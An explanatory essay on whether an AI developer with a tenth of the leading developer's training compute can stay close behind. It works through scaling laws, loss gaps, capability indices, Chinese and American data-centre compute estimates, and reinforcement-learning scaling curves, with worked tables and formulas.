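# Why an AI developer with a tenth of the training compute can stay close behind the leader

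## What is the claim, and what does a reader need to know to test it?

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, begins as a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. Its developer feeds it text and changes the parameters step by step to make the network better at predicting what comes next. Nearly all of that work is multiplication and addition on specialised chips. The total number of operations is the model's training compute, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). For the most notable models, training compute has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Few organisations can afford such growth, and export rules prevent some of them from buying the best chips, so developers now differ in training compute by large factors.

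Some researchers argue that an AI developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute can stay close behind, and their case is mostly arithmetic. If capability grows with the logarithm of training compute, or more slowly than that, each tenfold increase in compute adds no more capability than the one before, and the smaller developer is only one such increase behind. That increase adds little capability, and the smaller developer can narrow the gap further by copying much of what the leader had to discover.

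The leader is the developer with the most capable model at a given time. A follower reaches the same level later, or with less compute. The follower can learn some of what the leader discovered with very little effort. If the leader publishes its recipe (the architecture, data preparation, training settings and order of training stages that produced the model), the follower can skip the failed experiments behind it. If the leader announces only the result, the follower still has proof of feasibility, meaning it knows that the result is possible and that the method is worth searching for. A follower who can query the leader's model can also train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation.

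*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, MIT, 2025) concludes that even companies whose computing budgets grow exponentially faster than everyone else's will end up with little advantage in capability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) is more cautious, arguing that large investors keep reaching new capabilities first, though diminishing returns could shrink their lead. The main qualifications concern the other uses of compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that it is harder for export controls to affect a single training run than a whole AI ecosystem, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the value of extra compute lies in faster research and wider deployment.

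### Logarithms, loss and concave returns

The base-ten logarithm of a power of ten is its number of zeros, so it is 24 for 10²⁴ and 25 for 10²⁵. To go from a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP to one of 10²⁵, a developer has to add nine times the compute of the smaller run, and the logarithm rises by one. Going from 10²³ to 10²⁴ also raises it by one, with a tenth as much added compute. Anything that grows with the logarithm of compute therefore has concave returns, meaning that each further unit of compute adds less than the one before.

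This means that a tenfold deficit in compute produces the same gap in capability at every scale, so a developer at 10²⁴ FLOP trails one at 10²⁵ by as much as a developer at 10²⁶ trails one at 10²⁷. That gap may be large or small, depending on the slope, which is the amount of capability gained from each tenfold increase in compute and can only be found by measurement.

The "or more slowly" in the claim comes from loss, the measure that developers minimise in training. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.1 corresponds to uncertainty among about eight equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.8 to about six. Loss has a floor above zero because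 people do not write entirely predictably. The part above that floor, which more compute can remove, is called the reducible loss.

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that relates compute to loss. Gundlach and colleagues use a version that descends from DeepMind's "Chinchilla" experiments of 2022:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is training compute in FLOP, on the assumption that the developer has split it sensibly between a larger model and more text. The 1.7 is the floor and the other term is the reducible loss. Since 10^(−0.155) is about 0.70, every tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of whatever reducible loss remains. Round numbers in the formula give these values:

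| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 0.416 | 2.116 | |
| 10²³ | 0.291 | 1.991 | 0.125 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.204 | 1.904 | 0.087 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.143 | 1.843 | 0.061 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.100 | 1.800 | 0.043 |
| 10²⁷ | 0.070 | 1.770 | 0.030 |

The numbers in the last column shrink down the table, so a tenfold compute deficit raises loss by 0.125 in the top row and by 0.030 in the bottom row. If loss fell with the logarithm of compute, every row would show the same difference. The lower rows extrapolate well past the training runs used for the original fit. Loss also measures how well a model predicts text, which is not why people buy models, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that tiny differences in loss may go with large differences in capability.

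### Compute ratio, capability gap and time lag

People who argue about who is ahead in AI often confuse three quantities. The compute ratio is the leader's training compute divided by the follower's. The capability gap is the difference between their models on some measure at the same date. The time lag is how long the follower takes to match a score after the leader reaches it.

The compute ratio, the capability gap and the time lag can move in different directions. Suppose that a leader trains with 10²³ FLOP and a follower with 10²². The leader's compute rises tenfold every eighteen months, slightly faster than the historical trend, the follower's rises tenfold every two years, and nothing else changes. After six years the leader is at 10²⁷ and the follower at 10²⁵, so the compute ratio has grown from 10 to 100. The capability gap, measured in loss, has shrunk from 0.125 to 0.073. The time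 lag, which is how long ago the leader passed the follower's current level, has doubled from eighteen months to three years. It would be accurate to say that the leader is pulling away, based on the compute ratio, or that the follower is closing in, based on the loss.

The example depends on measuring the gap in loss. On a measure that rises with the logarithm of compute, the follower would have fallen from one step behind to two, so the gap would have doubled along with the lag. The weaker version of the claim holds under logarithmic returns, where the gap stays constant if the compute ratio is fixed but widens if the ratio grows. The stronger version, in which the gap shrinks even as the ratio grows, requires returns slower than logarithmic.

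The assumption that nothing else changes is also false, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the gains from better algorithms and data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that developers need around six times less training compute each year to reach a given capability. When someone has already reached that capability, the yearly saving is called catch-up algorithmic progress. It lets a follower on a flat budget keep improving if it learns of the better methods. The leader can use them too, so shared progress doesn't change the ratio between their effective compute.

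### How researchers measure the gap

Loss is a poor way to compare models from rival companies, because the companies train on different text and seldom publish their loss figures. Public comparisons rely on benchmarks, which are scored sets of questions or tasks. The maximum score is 100%, so two models close to it will look alike however much they differ on other tasks. A test that every model passes would therefore make any follower seem to have caught up.

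The research group Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get around the ceiling on benchmark scores. The index uses a statistical model to combine results from 41 benchmarks. Each AI model gets a number for its capability, and each benchmark gets two numbers, one for its difficulty and one for how steeply scores climb as capability rises. The capability scale has no maximum, and Epoch AI set its units arbitrarily by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

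Epoch AI intends the scale to be linear, so that ten points mean as much at 140 as at 100. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the intervals follow from modelling assumptions, much as they do with IQ. The objection matters to anyone who wants to call a gap of so many points small. According to Epoch AI, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the task time horizon when the index came out. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a set chance of success, usually 50%. At that rate, a model that manages three-hour tasks scores eight points higher than one that manages one-hour tasks.

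Much of the evidence on followers concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Outsiders can run and test these models, so they are a convenient but imperfect stand-in for the follower. A company may hold back its best model, and a leader may release an open-weight one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts them an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, behind the best closed models in the first part of 2026. Neither figure shows how much less training compute the open-weight models used. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to the benchmarks, in which case the true gap is wider than the index shows.

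### How large the compute gaps are in late 2026

A tenfold compute deficit is realistic. In November 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compared Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

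The estimate for Horinger starts from satellite images. The number and size of the cooling units on the roofs indicate how much heat a building can shed, and hence how much power its computers can draw. Huawei's chip sales over time then suggest which chips fill the racks, in this case about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C and 8,000 of the older 910B. To compare these with American hardware, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is its figure for the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100 chip. A 910C counts as about 0.76 units. Horinger comes to 81,000 units, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000, compared with 1.11 million in Epoch AI's directory entry *Colossus 2*. By the central estimates, Colossus 2 has about 14 times as many units as Horinger, but the interval for Horinger alone allows a ratio from about 8 to about 30.

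These figures don't yet give a ratio of training compute, because a data centre's capacity is a rate, in operations per second, while a model's training compute is a total. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the site's peak as 1.6 × 10²⁰ low-precision operations per second. If Huawei put every working chip there on one training run for ninety days, at a third of peak speed (both figures are illustrative), the run would total about 4 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about forty times the 10²⁵ operations that, according to Pilz and colleagues, GPT-4 was the first model to exceed. A developer can also make up for having fewer chips by training for longer. If its site has a fourteenth of a rival's capacity but it trains for four times as long, the rival uses only three and a half times as much compute.

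Developers also share sites and spread their work across several. Anthropic, the coding company Cursor, and SpaceXAI, which owns the chips, all use Colossus 2. Epoch AI's records show that Anthropic also uses several Amazon sites. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's whole fleet amounts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, more than any single campus holds. It also notes that developers use these sites to run experiments and serve customers as well as to train models. Cottier and Bye point out that Horinger probably serves a mix of customers too.

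Other ways of counting give other ratios. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI compute, but that a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Somala and Bye (2026) compare chip supply in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* and find that Huawei produces roughly 25 times less total compute than Nvidia. A scaling law requires a narrower figure, the ratio of the operations used to train one model to those used to train another. Pilz and colleagues observed as early as 2023 that leading developers had grown reluctant to disclose those counts. Because the scale is logarithmic, the missing figure matters less than it might seem. A ratio of 3.5 is about half a tenfold step and a ratio of 25 is about 1.4 steps, so they differ by less than one row of the table.

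## How large a gap does a tenfold compute deficit leave?

Suppose the leader always trains with ten times the follower's compute as both budgets grow, and both developers use the same training recipe. They then move along the same curve relating compute to capability, and the shape of that curve alone determines whether the capability gap grows, holds or shrinks. In reality the compute ratio may widen, but holding it at ten isolates the curve's effect.

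### Three curves at a fixed ratio

If capability grows logarithmically with training compute, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability, s. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute therefore trails by s, however much compute the leader uses.

Loss follows a power law that falls towards a floor:

L = L₀ + A × C^(−a)

L₀ is the floor, A sets the scale, and the exponent a sets how fast the reducible loss falls. The follower's reducible loss is A × (C/10)^(−a), which is 10^a times the leader's. Subtracting one loss from the other cancels the floor and leaves:

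gap = A × C^(−a) × (10^a − 1)

The bracketed term is constant and C^(−a) falls as C grows, so the gap shrinks in proportion to the leader's reducible loss. But the follower's reducible loss is always 10^a times the leader's.

A score on a fixed test has a maximum, just as loss has a minimum. When the leader gets near the maximum, its score stops rising, and the gap vanishes once the follower's compute has grown tenfold. But test scores tend to rise slowly, then steeply, then slowly again, so the gap in scores, unlike the gap in loss, can become very large before it disappears.

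On all three curves, when the leader has ten times the follower's compute, the gap equals the curve's average slope between them, measured per tenfold increase in compute. As compute grows, the gap therefore approaches zero only if the slope does. If the slope settles at a positive value, the gap settles at the same value. If returns are exactly logarithmic, the gap stays at s.

The gap can widen even when returns to compute are concave. If capability grew as C^0.1, for example, each tenfold increase in compute would add 26% more capability than the previous one, so the follower would fall further behind. The gap can also shrink without capability having a ceiling. If capability grew with the square root of log C, it would rise without limit while the gap slowly approached zero.

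### The gap in loss

In the scaling law that Gundlach and colleagues use, reducible loss falls with compute at an exponent of 0.155, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute has 1.43 times the leader's reducible loss at any scale. The multiple would be 1.21 at a compute ratio of 3.5 and 1.65 at a ratio of 25. The absolute gap in loss shrinks as both developers scale up. With a tenfold deficit, it is 0.043 when the leader trains with 10²⁶ FLOP and 0.021 at 10²⁸. It halves whenever both multiply their compute by about 87, which takes a little over three years at the historical growth of roughly fourfold a year. A gap of 0.043 means that the leader's model assigns the actual next token a probability about 4% higher, on a geometric average.

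These figures depend on the fitted exponent, and the best-known fit contained errors. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the 2022 DeepMind estimate from which this law derives. They had no access to the raw data, so they recovered the size, compute and loss of 240 training runs from the position and colour of the points in an image of a published scatter plot. DeepMind's curve fitted these points poorly. DeepMind's software had stopped searching too early, and its paper had rounded the results. Error margins as narrow as those it reported would have required about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

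The corrected law is L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. If a developer splits its compute between the two in the best way, the exponents α and β combine into a single compute exponent, αβ/(α + β). *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which surveys published exponents, uses this formula to get 0.154 for the original Chinchilla law. The corrected law gives 0.178. On the usual assumption of six operations per parameter per token, the two laws compare as follows:

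| | Law used by Gundlach and colleagues | Law from Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gap when the leader has 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.087 | 0.072 |
| Gap when the leader has 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Gap when the leader has 10²⁸ FLOP | 0.021 | 0.014 |
| Follower's reducible loss as a multiple of the leader's | 1.43 | 1.51 |

The correction makes the gap smaller in absolute terms but larger relative to the loss that remains above the floor. Its higher exponent widens the relative gap, but also shrinks the remaining loss faster as compute grows. The floors of the two laws differ by 0.12, more than the whole gap at 10²⁴, but this doesn't affect the gap because the leader and follower have the same floor under either law.

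Gundlach and colleagues also quote a much lower exponent, 0.057, from OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling. With that value, the follower's reducible loss would be only 14% above the leader's, but the gap would take more than five tenfold increases in compute to halve. There are reasons to give the older figure less weight. The 2020 study and the 2022 Chinchilla study disagreed about how to divide compute between parameters and text, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) recounts how later researchers traced most of the disagreement to differences in counting parameters and tuning the training runs. Its own tests support the Chinchilla advice on dividing compute, although that is a narrower question than how fast loss falls.

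Some published exponents are lower still, but they describe how total loss falls with compute rather than reducible loss. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* finds exponents of 0.029 to 0.030 for total loss in its larger training runs. Total loss includes the floor, which extra compute doesn't lower, so it always falls by a smaller percentage than reducible loss. The law in the left-hand column of the table would show an exponent of about 0.035 if someone measured its total loss between 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP.

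Extrapolating the curves far beyond the data is a more serious problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted a curve in the standard way to each of four published sets of training runs, including the reconstruction by Besiroglu and colleagues. They then searched for other parameter values that matched the same runs at least as well, and extended the curves to 300 times the largest run. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between curves by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Part of that spread came from imperfect fitting, but in a synthetic example, two curves both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

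Even a factor of 14 is larger than the tenfold deficit, so someone using such a fit could not tell whether a given loss at that distance belonged to the leader or the follower. The leader would still be ahead, since both developers are on whichever curve is the true one. The size of the gap is less certain, because the rival curves also have different slopes. Training the largest model in the Chinchilla experiments on the largest dataset would have taken about 5 × 10²² operations, so 10²⁶ is at least 2,000 times what any of those experiments used. The figure of 0.021 at 10²⁸ is a worked example, not a forecast.

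### The gap on a capability scale

Ho and colleagues looked for the same relation in benchmark results. Their method is the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, here applied to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It assumes that each score follows an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(steepness × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fixed the units by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of zero and a steepness of one. They did not use training compute in this step, so the method assumes no relation between compute and capability.

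They brought in compute afterwards, with a straight line:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k determines how much capability the follower loses by having less compute, and b represents the quality of the recipe. Three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, had suitable data. The slopes were 0.18 for the first Llama, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, averaging 0.168. A tenfold increase in compute raises its natural logarithm by 2.303, so it adds about 0.39 units of capability at the average slope, and between 0.28 and 0.46 across the three families.

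On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 is at 1.60 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1.97, a difference of 0.37. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5, at their high settings, are also 0.37 apart. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, so a tenfold step, which is 0.39 units, is worth about 70% of a year's progress. Judging by the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on both scales, the same step is about nine to eleven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By Ho and colleagues' formula relating capability to task time horizon, it multiplies the time horizon by about four. If the follower's model could manage one-hour tasks, the leader's could manage four-hour tasks. That is close behind for a field that moves this fast, but a customer with a three-hour task would notice the difference.

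A straight line against log compute is the logarithmic case, in which the gap never shrinks. Twelve models are too few to show whether the line is bending. Llama 3.1, the newest of the three families, has the lowest slope, but Llama 2 has a higher slope than its predecessor. Ho and colleagues themselves distrust the Llama 3.1 figure, though they found no good reason to leave it out.

A constant gap in capability can still almost disappear from the scores on a particular test. On a benchmark as steep as WinoGrande, a leader scoring 55% is 0.39 units of capability ahead of a follower scoring 45%. Once the leader reaches 98%, the same difference in capability puts it less than one percentage point ahead.

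### Why differences in method distort the slope

Ho and colleagues compared models only within the same family because those models share a training recipe. Developers who spend more on compute also tend to have newer methods, so fitting one line to all developers' models would overstate the effect of compute by including gains from the methods.

Suppose a leader has ten times the follower's compute and a recipe that gets three times as much out of each operation. Its effective compute is thirty times the follower's, and the gap is 0.57 units instead of the 0.39 that compute alone would produce. An analyst who ignored the difference in recipes would overestimate the slope by almost half. If the smaller developer had the better recipe, the analyst would underestimate the slope. If that recipe were ten times as efficient, the two models would be equal, and extra compute would seem to have no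 effect.

A single overhaul of training methods can save enough compute to offset a tenfold deficit. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes nine months spent rebuilding the company's methods for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Meta fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and found that the new recipe reached the same capability with less than a tenth of the compute that its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, would have needed.

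Distillation causes a similar distortion, since the student's compute total omits the compute behind the teacher model. Ho and colleagues therefore excluded distilled models from their estimate of algorithmic progress. They could not rule out that better methods change the slope. Their equation assumes that a new method improves every model by the same amount, whatever its compute. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that the benefit of a new method often fades as compute grows, so the company tests each change on models of several sizes before adopting it. Methods whose benefit fades would help a small developer more than a large one.

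### Costly progress and broken predictions

"Diminishing returns to scaling" can mean that each improvement takes more compute than the last. Scaling laws have implied this from the start, because it is what a small exponent means.

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the scaling laws in this sense, as showing that progress takes very large increases in compute. In OpenAI's 2020 results, cutting a model's loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times as much compute. If accuracy is the reciprocal of loss, the compute required rises with roughly the twentieth power of accuracy, and computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable when the computation it requires grows that fast. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used around 70 times as much compute as the model before. Ord grants that each was a visible advance, but points out that in most fields a seventyfold increase in resources would have to produce one.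 Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given accuracy, but they don't change how steeply that requirement rises as accuracy improves.

The follower stays close because each GPT generation takes about 70 times as much compute as the last. A factor of 70 is 1.85 tenfold steps, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is a little over half a generation behind, if nothing else differs. Ord also suggests that leaders keep spending because a better model's revenue may rise much faster than its technical scores. If so, a small gap in capability could be worth a great deal of money, and the follower could be close technically but far behind in revenue.

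Whether the gap shrinks or grows also depends on how it is measured. If loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, the gap in loss shrinks by 11% each time both developers increase their compute tenfold. The gap in accuracy, which Ord measures as the reciprocal of loss, grows by 12%.

"Diminishing returns" can also mean that results are worse than an extrapolation of the known power laws, and *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* uses the phrase only in this sense. If the curve flattened beyond some amount of compute, the leader would reach the flat part first and the follower would catch up faster than the power laws imply. A disappointing model is by itself weak evidence of a flattening curve, because its developer may have made mistakes that a rival will avoid.

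For pretraining, the public evidence from 2026 favours the scaling laws. The Marin team, which trains models in the open, published a predicted loss of 2.252 for a run of 10²³ FLOP before starting it. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the finished model had a lower loss than predicted. (The number can't be compared with the losses above, which were measured on different text.) Publishing forecasts in advance keeps a team from reporting only the ones that worked. The Marin community's report on its Delphi models, cited in FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, is titled *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit*. At that same distance, Mlodozeniec and Frei found that equally good fits gave widely different predictions. The two findings are compatible, because one of many plausible curves can turn out to be right, even though a good fit could not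 have guaranteed it.

Microsoft and Meta also still plan their pretraining with scaling laws fitted to small models, though neither has any reason to publicize a failed forecast. Marin's run was about 4,000 times smaller than the illustrative ninety-day run at Horinger, so it doesn't rule out a bend in the scaling trend at the scale where leaders now work.

Microsoft AI describes one way such a bend could arise. A larger model uses up the new information in a body of text sooner, after which further training on that text adds little. A shortage of fresh text would therefore slow the leader before it slowed the follower.

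### Reinforcement learning may have a ceiling

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and the training software strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of GPU time (a GPU is the kind of chip used for training) to find out how the results depend on compute. Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured how often it solved 1,000 others that the researchers had held back. An S-shaped curve with a ceiling fitted the results more reliably than a power law:

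R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems solved, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling. C is now the compute spent on RL alone. C_mid is the compute that yields half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a long run and correctly predicted its course up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

For their preferred recipe, which they call ScaleRL, B was about 2 in one set of comparisons. With that value, a tenfold deficit in RL compute has these effects:

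| Leader's RL compute | Leader's share of the possible gain | Follower's share |
|---|---|---|
| C_mid | 50% | 1% |
| 3.2 × C_mid | 91% | 9% |
| 10 × C_mid | 99% | 50% |
| 100 × C_mid | 99.99% | 99% |

The gap eventually closes because performance has a ceiling. In the middle of the range, however, a tenfold compute deficit can leave the follower with hardly any of the gain while the leader has nearly all of it. The pretraining curve shows no similar pattern.

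The ceiling can also be raised. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 by doing the model's final calculation step at higher numerical precision. Letting the model write longer answers also raised it, although progress was slower at first. Starting from a larger model raised it too, and the larger model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final result with a sixth of the RL compute. If a leader has used its extra pretraining compute to build a larger model, the two developers are on different curves, and the gap approaches the difference between their ceilings instead of zero. A follower with a better recipe could have the higher ceiling.

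Other developers have not seen a ceiling. Meta reports that its model's scores rose in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of RL steps, and Microsoft AI reports the same over thousands of steps. The disagreement matters because, if one developer always has ten times the compute of another, the gap between their scores stays constant as long as the line continues, whereas a ceiling would eventually close it.

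*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the straight line with the ceiling curve. The researchers trained one model on mathematics and another on mathematics and programming, fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps, and continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. Over the first 200 steps, the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the mathematics model stayed closer to the straight line, while the model trained on both subjects levelled off as the ceiling curve predicted. The paper also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that both formulas approximate the same underlying process over a short range. A good fit to either is therefore poor evidence about what happens after another tenfold increase in compute, and this test covered less than a doubling.

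The gap here depends on the ratio of RL compute, which a follower can choose to some extent. Khatri and colleagues put the RL run behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. If a leader used that share, a follower that pretrained with a tenth as much compute could match the leader's entire RL run with compute equal to 37.5% of its own pretraining. Matching the run takes more compute as leaders shift towards RL, and OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

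## Does the gap still shrink when the leader's spending keeps pulling away?

If the leader always has ten times the follower's training compute, the gap in loss shrinks as both developers grow. But leaders have raised their spending much faster than most others can, so if a follower's budget stays flat, the compute ratio multiplies every year. Gundlach and colleagues argue that the gap in loss closes even then, using a model simple enough to work through by hand.

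### A flat budget against one that grows 3.57-fold a year

Two developers each start with $1,000 of training compute, which buys about 10²⁰ FLOP. The follower keeps spending $1,000 on each new model, while the leader multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year. Gundlach and colleagues get that figure by dividing the historical growth in training compute, about fivefold a year, by the growth that came from cheaper hardware.

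Both developers benefit from general progress. Each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations, and better algorithms get 2.8 times as much out of each operation. The follower's effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year (1.4 × 2.8) at no extra cost, while the leader's grows about 14-fold (3.92 × 3.57). Putting both into the scaling law, with its exponent of 0.155, cancels the floor and leaves:

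gap after t years = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

The 0.85 is the reducible loss at 10²⁰ FLOP, where both developers start. The follower's reducible loss falls by 19% a year and the leader's by 34%.

| Years | Leader's spending as a multiple of the follower's | Follower's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
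| 3.3 | 70 | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.202 |
| 5 | 580 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |

The gap rises at first because both developers have plenty of loss left to remove, and 34% of a large number is more than 19% of a similar one. Later the leader has so little left that its 34% is the smaller amount. The gap peaks when the two amounts are equal:

t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years

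Gundlach and colleagues start the $1,000 case in 2017, so the peak falls in 2020 and the last row of the table in 2027. By then the leader spends about $340 million on a model, while the follower still spends $1,000.

Most of that money reduces the leader's loss very little. If the leader had stopped raising its budget after year five, the gap in year ten would be 0.064 instead of 0.088, so the last 580-fold increase in spending adds 0.024 to the gap. Gundlach and colleagues simulated a halt after five years and also found that it made little difference.

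The follower looks worse on the other measures of the gap. In year ten its reducible loss is seven times the leader's, and that multiple grows by 22% a year. The time lag also grows, because the follower's effective compute grows only 52% as fast as the leader's on a logarithmic scale. After ten years, the follower is where the leader was 4.8 years earlier.

The date of the peak depends heavily on the exponent. With the value of 0.057 from OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, the formula puts the peak at 9.1 years (Gundlach and colleagues round this to about ten), when the leader is spending roughly 100,000 times as much as the follower. With the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.178, the peak comes after 2.9 years. Whatever the exponent, the gap at its peak is 24% of the reducible loss at the start. With the lower exponent, the gap would grow throughout a five-year planning period.

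All of this concerns models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it carries over to reinforcement learning or training on model-generated text, because those methods let a developer change both what a model learns and how well it learns it.

### Which measures converge

Fixed text has a floor of unpredictability, and the floor turns out to be what matters. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, take up the question of which other measures behave like loss. (All three authors of the earlier paper are among them.) They treat a measure as a smooth function P(C) that never falls as effective compute C rises. Two developers start at C₀, and their effective compute grows each year by the factors a and b, where b is larger and both exceed one. The measure converges if

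P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t grows

for every choice of a, b and C₀.

Their first theorem is that the leader's and follower's scores converge on every measure with an upper limit. As compute grows without end, P approaches its least upper bound, M. The follower's compute grows more slowly but also without end, so both scores approach M and the difference between them shrinks to zero. Loss with its sign reversed has an upper limit, so the result of Gundlach and colleagues is a special case. The shape of the curve affects only how long convergence takes, and the theorem sets no limit on that.

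The condition is much stricter for a measure without a ceiling, which converges only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The theorem also requires that the measure's slope against log log C eventually only rises or only falls, which excludes erratic curves. Log log C grows so slowly that a developer has to square its compute to make the same gain again, going from 10¹³ to 10²⁶ and then to 10⁵².

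One logarithm is not enough because it turns exponential growth into a straight line. The logarithm of the leader's compute is log C₀ + t log b and the follower's is log C₀ + t log a, so the difference between them is t log(b/a), which increases by the same amount every year. After a second logarithm, the difference is the logarithm of the ratio of these two expressions. That ratio approaches log b / log a, which is 1.93 in the $1,000 example, so the difference approaches the natural logarithm of 1.93, or 0.66. The gap would therefore approach a constant on a measure that rises with log log C, and would close only on one that rises more slowly.

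Logarithmic returns therefore fail the test by enough to notice in practice. If the leader's spending pulls away so that the compute ratio is multiplied by 3.57 each year, the ratio grows by 0.55 of a tenfold step annually. On the slopes that Ho and colleagues measured, a tenfold step is worth nine to eleven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the gap would widen by five or six points a year. After ten years it would be 50 to 60 points, on a scale where 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5. Over the same period, the gap in loss between the two developers would have peaked and then fallen by more than half.

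The follower also does worse when budgets diverge than when their ratio stays fixed. If capability grows with the square root of log C, the gap slowly closes at a fixed ratio but grows with the square root of time if the budgets diverge exponentially.

The classification doesn't depend on compute continuing to grow exponentially. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the same measures converge if compute grows only as a power of time, though more slowly. Growth much slower than that could change the answer. They also point out that the leader's budget can keep pulling away only while its revenue justifies the expense.

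Scores on a fixed test cannot exceed 100%, but the length of task that a model can complete has no upper limit. A follower can therefore move closer to the leader in test scores while falling further behind in task length.

### Old capabilities get cheaper while new ones appear at the top

Pilz and colleagues describe the same process in terms of money. Hardware prices determine how many operations an investment buys, and algorithms determine how much performance those operations yield. Progress in either one increases performance at every level of investment.

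The movement has two effects. A given level of performance becomes cheaper, which lets followers reach levels that the leader has already reached. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys more performance, which lets the leader reach new levels. They call this the performance effect.

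In the $1,000 example, the leader spends $580,000 in year five to reach a certain loss. The follower reaches the same loss 4.7 years later for $1,000. In general, the follower achieves in year 1.93T what the leader first achieved in year T. Capabilities therefore keep spreading, but the leader always has them first, and the delay grows because the follower improves at about half the leader's speed.

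A ceiling on performance shrinks the leader's advantage. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which has been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. They add that a leader can keep its customers after losing its technical lead, for instance by building its model into products that people already use. In a contest such as automated trading, even a slightly better model can bring its owner most of the winnings.

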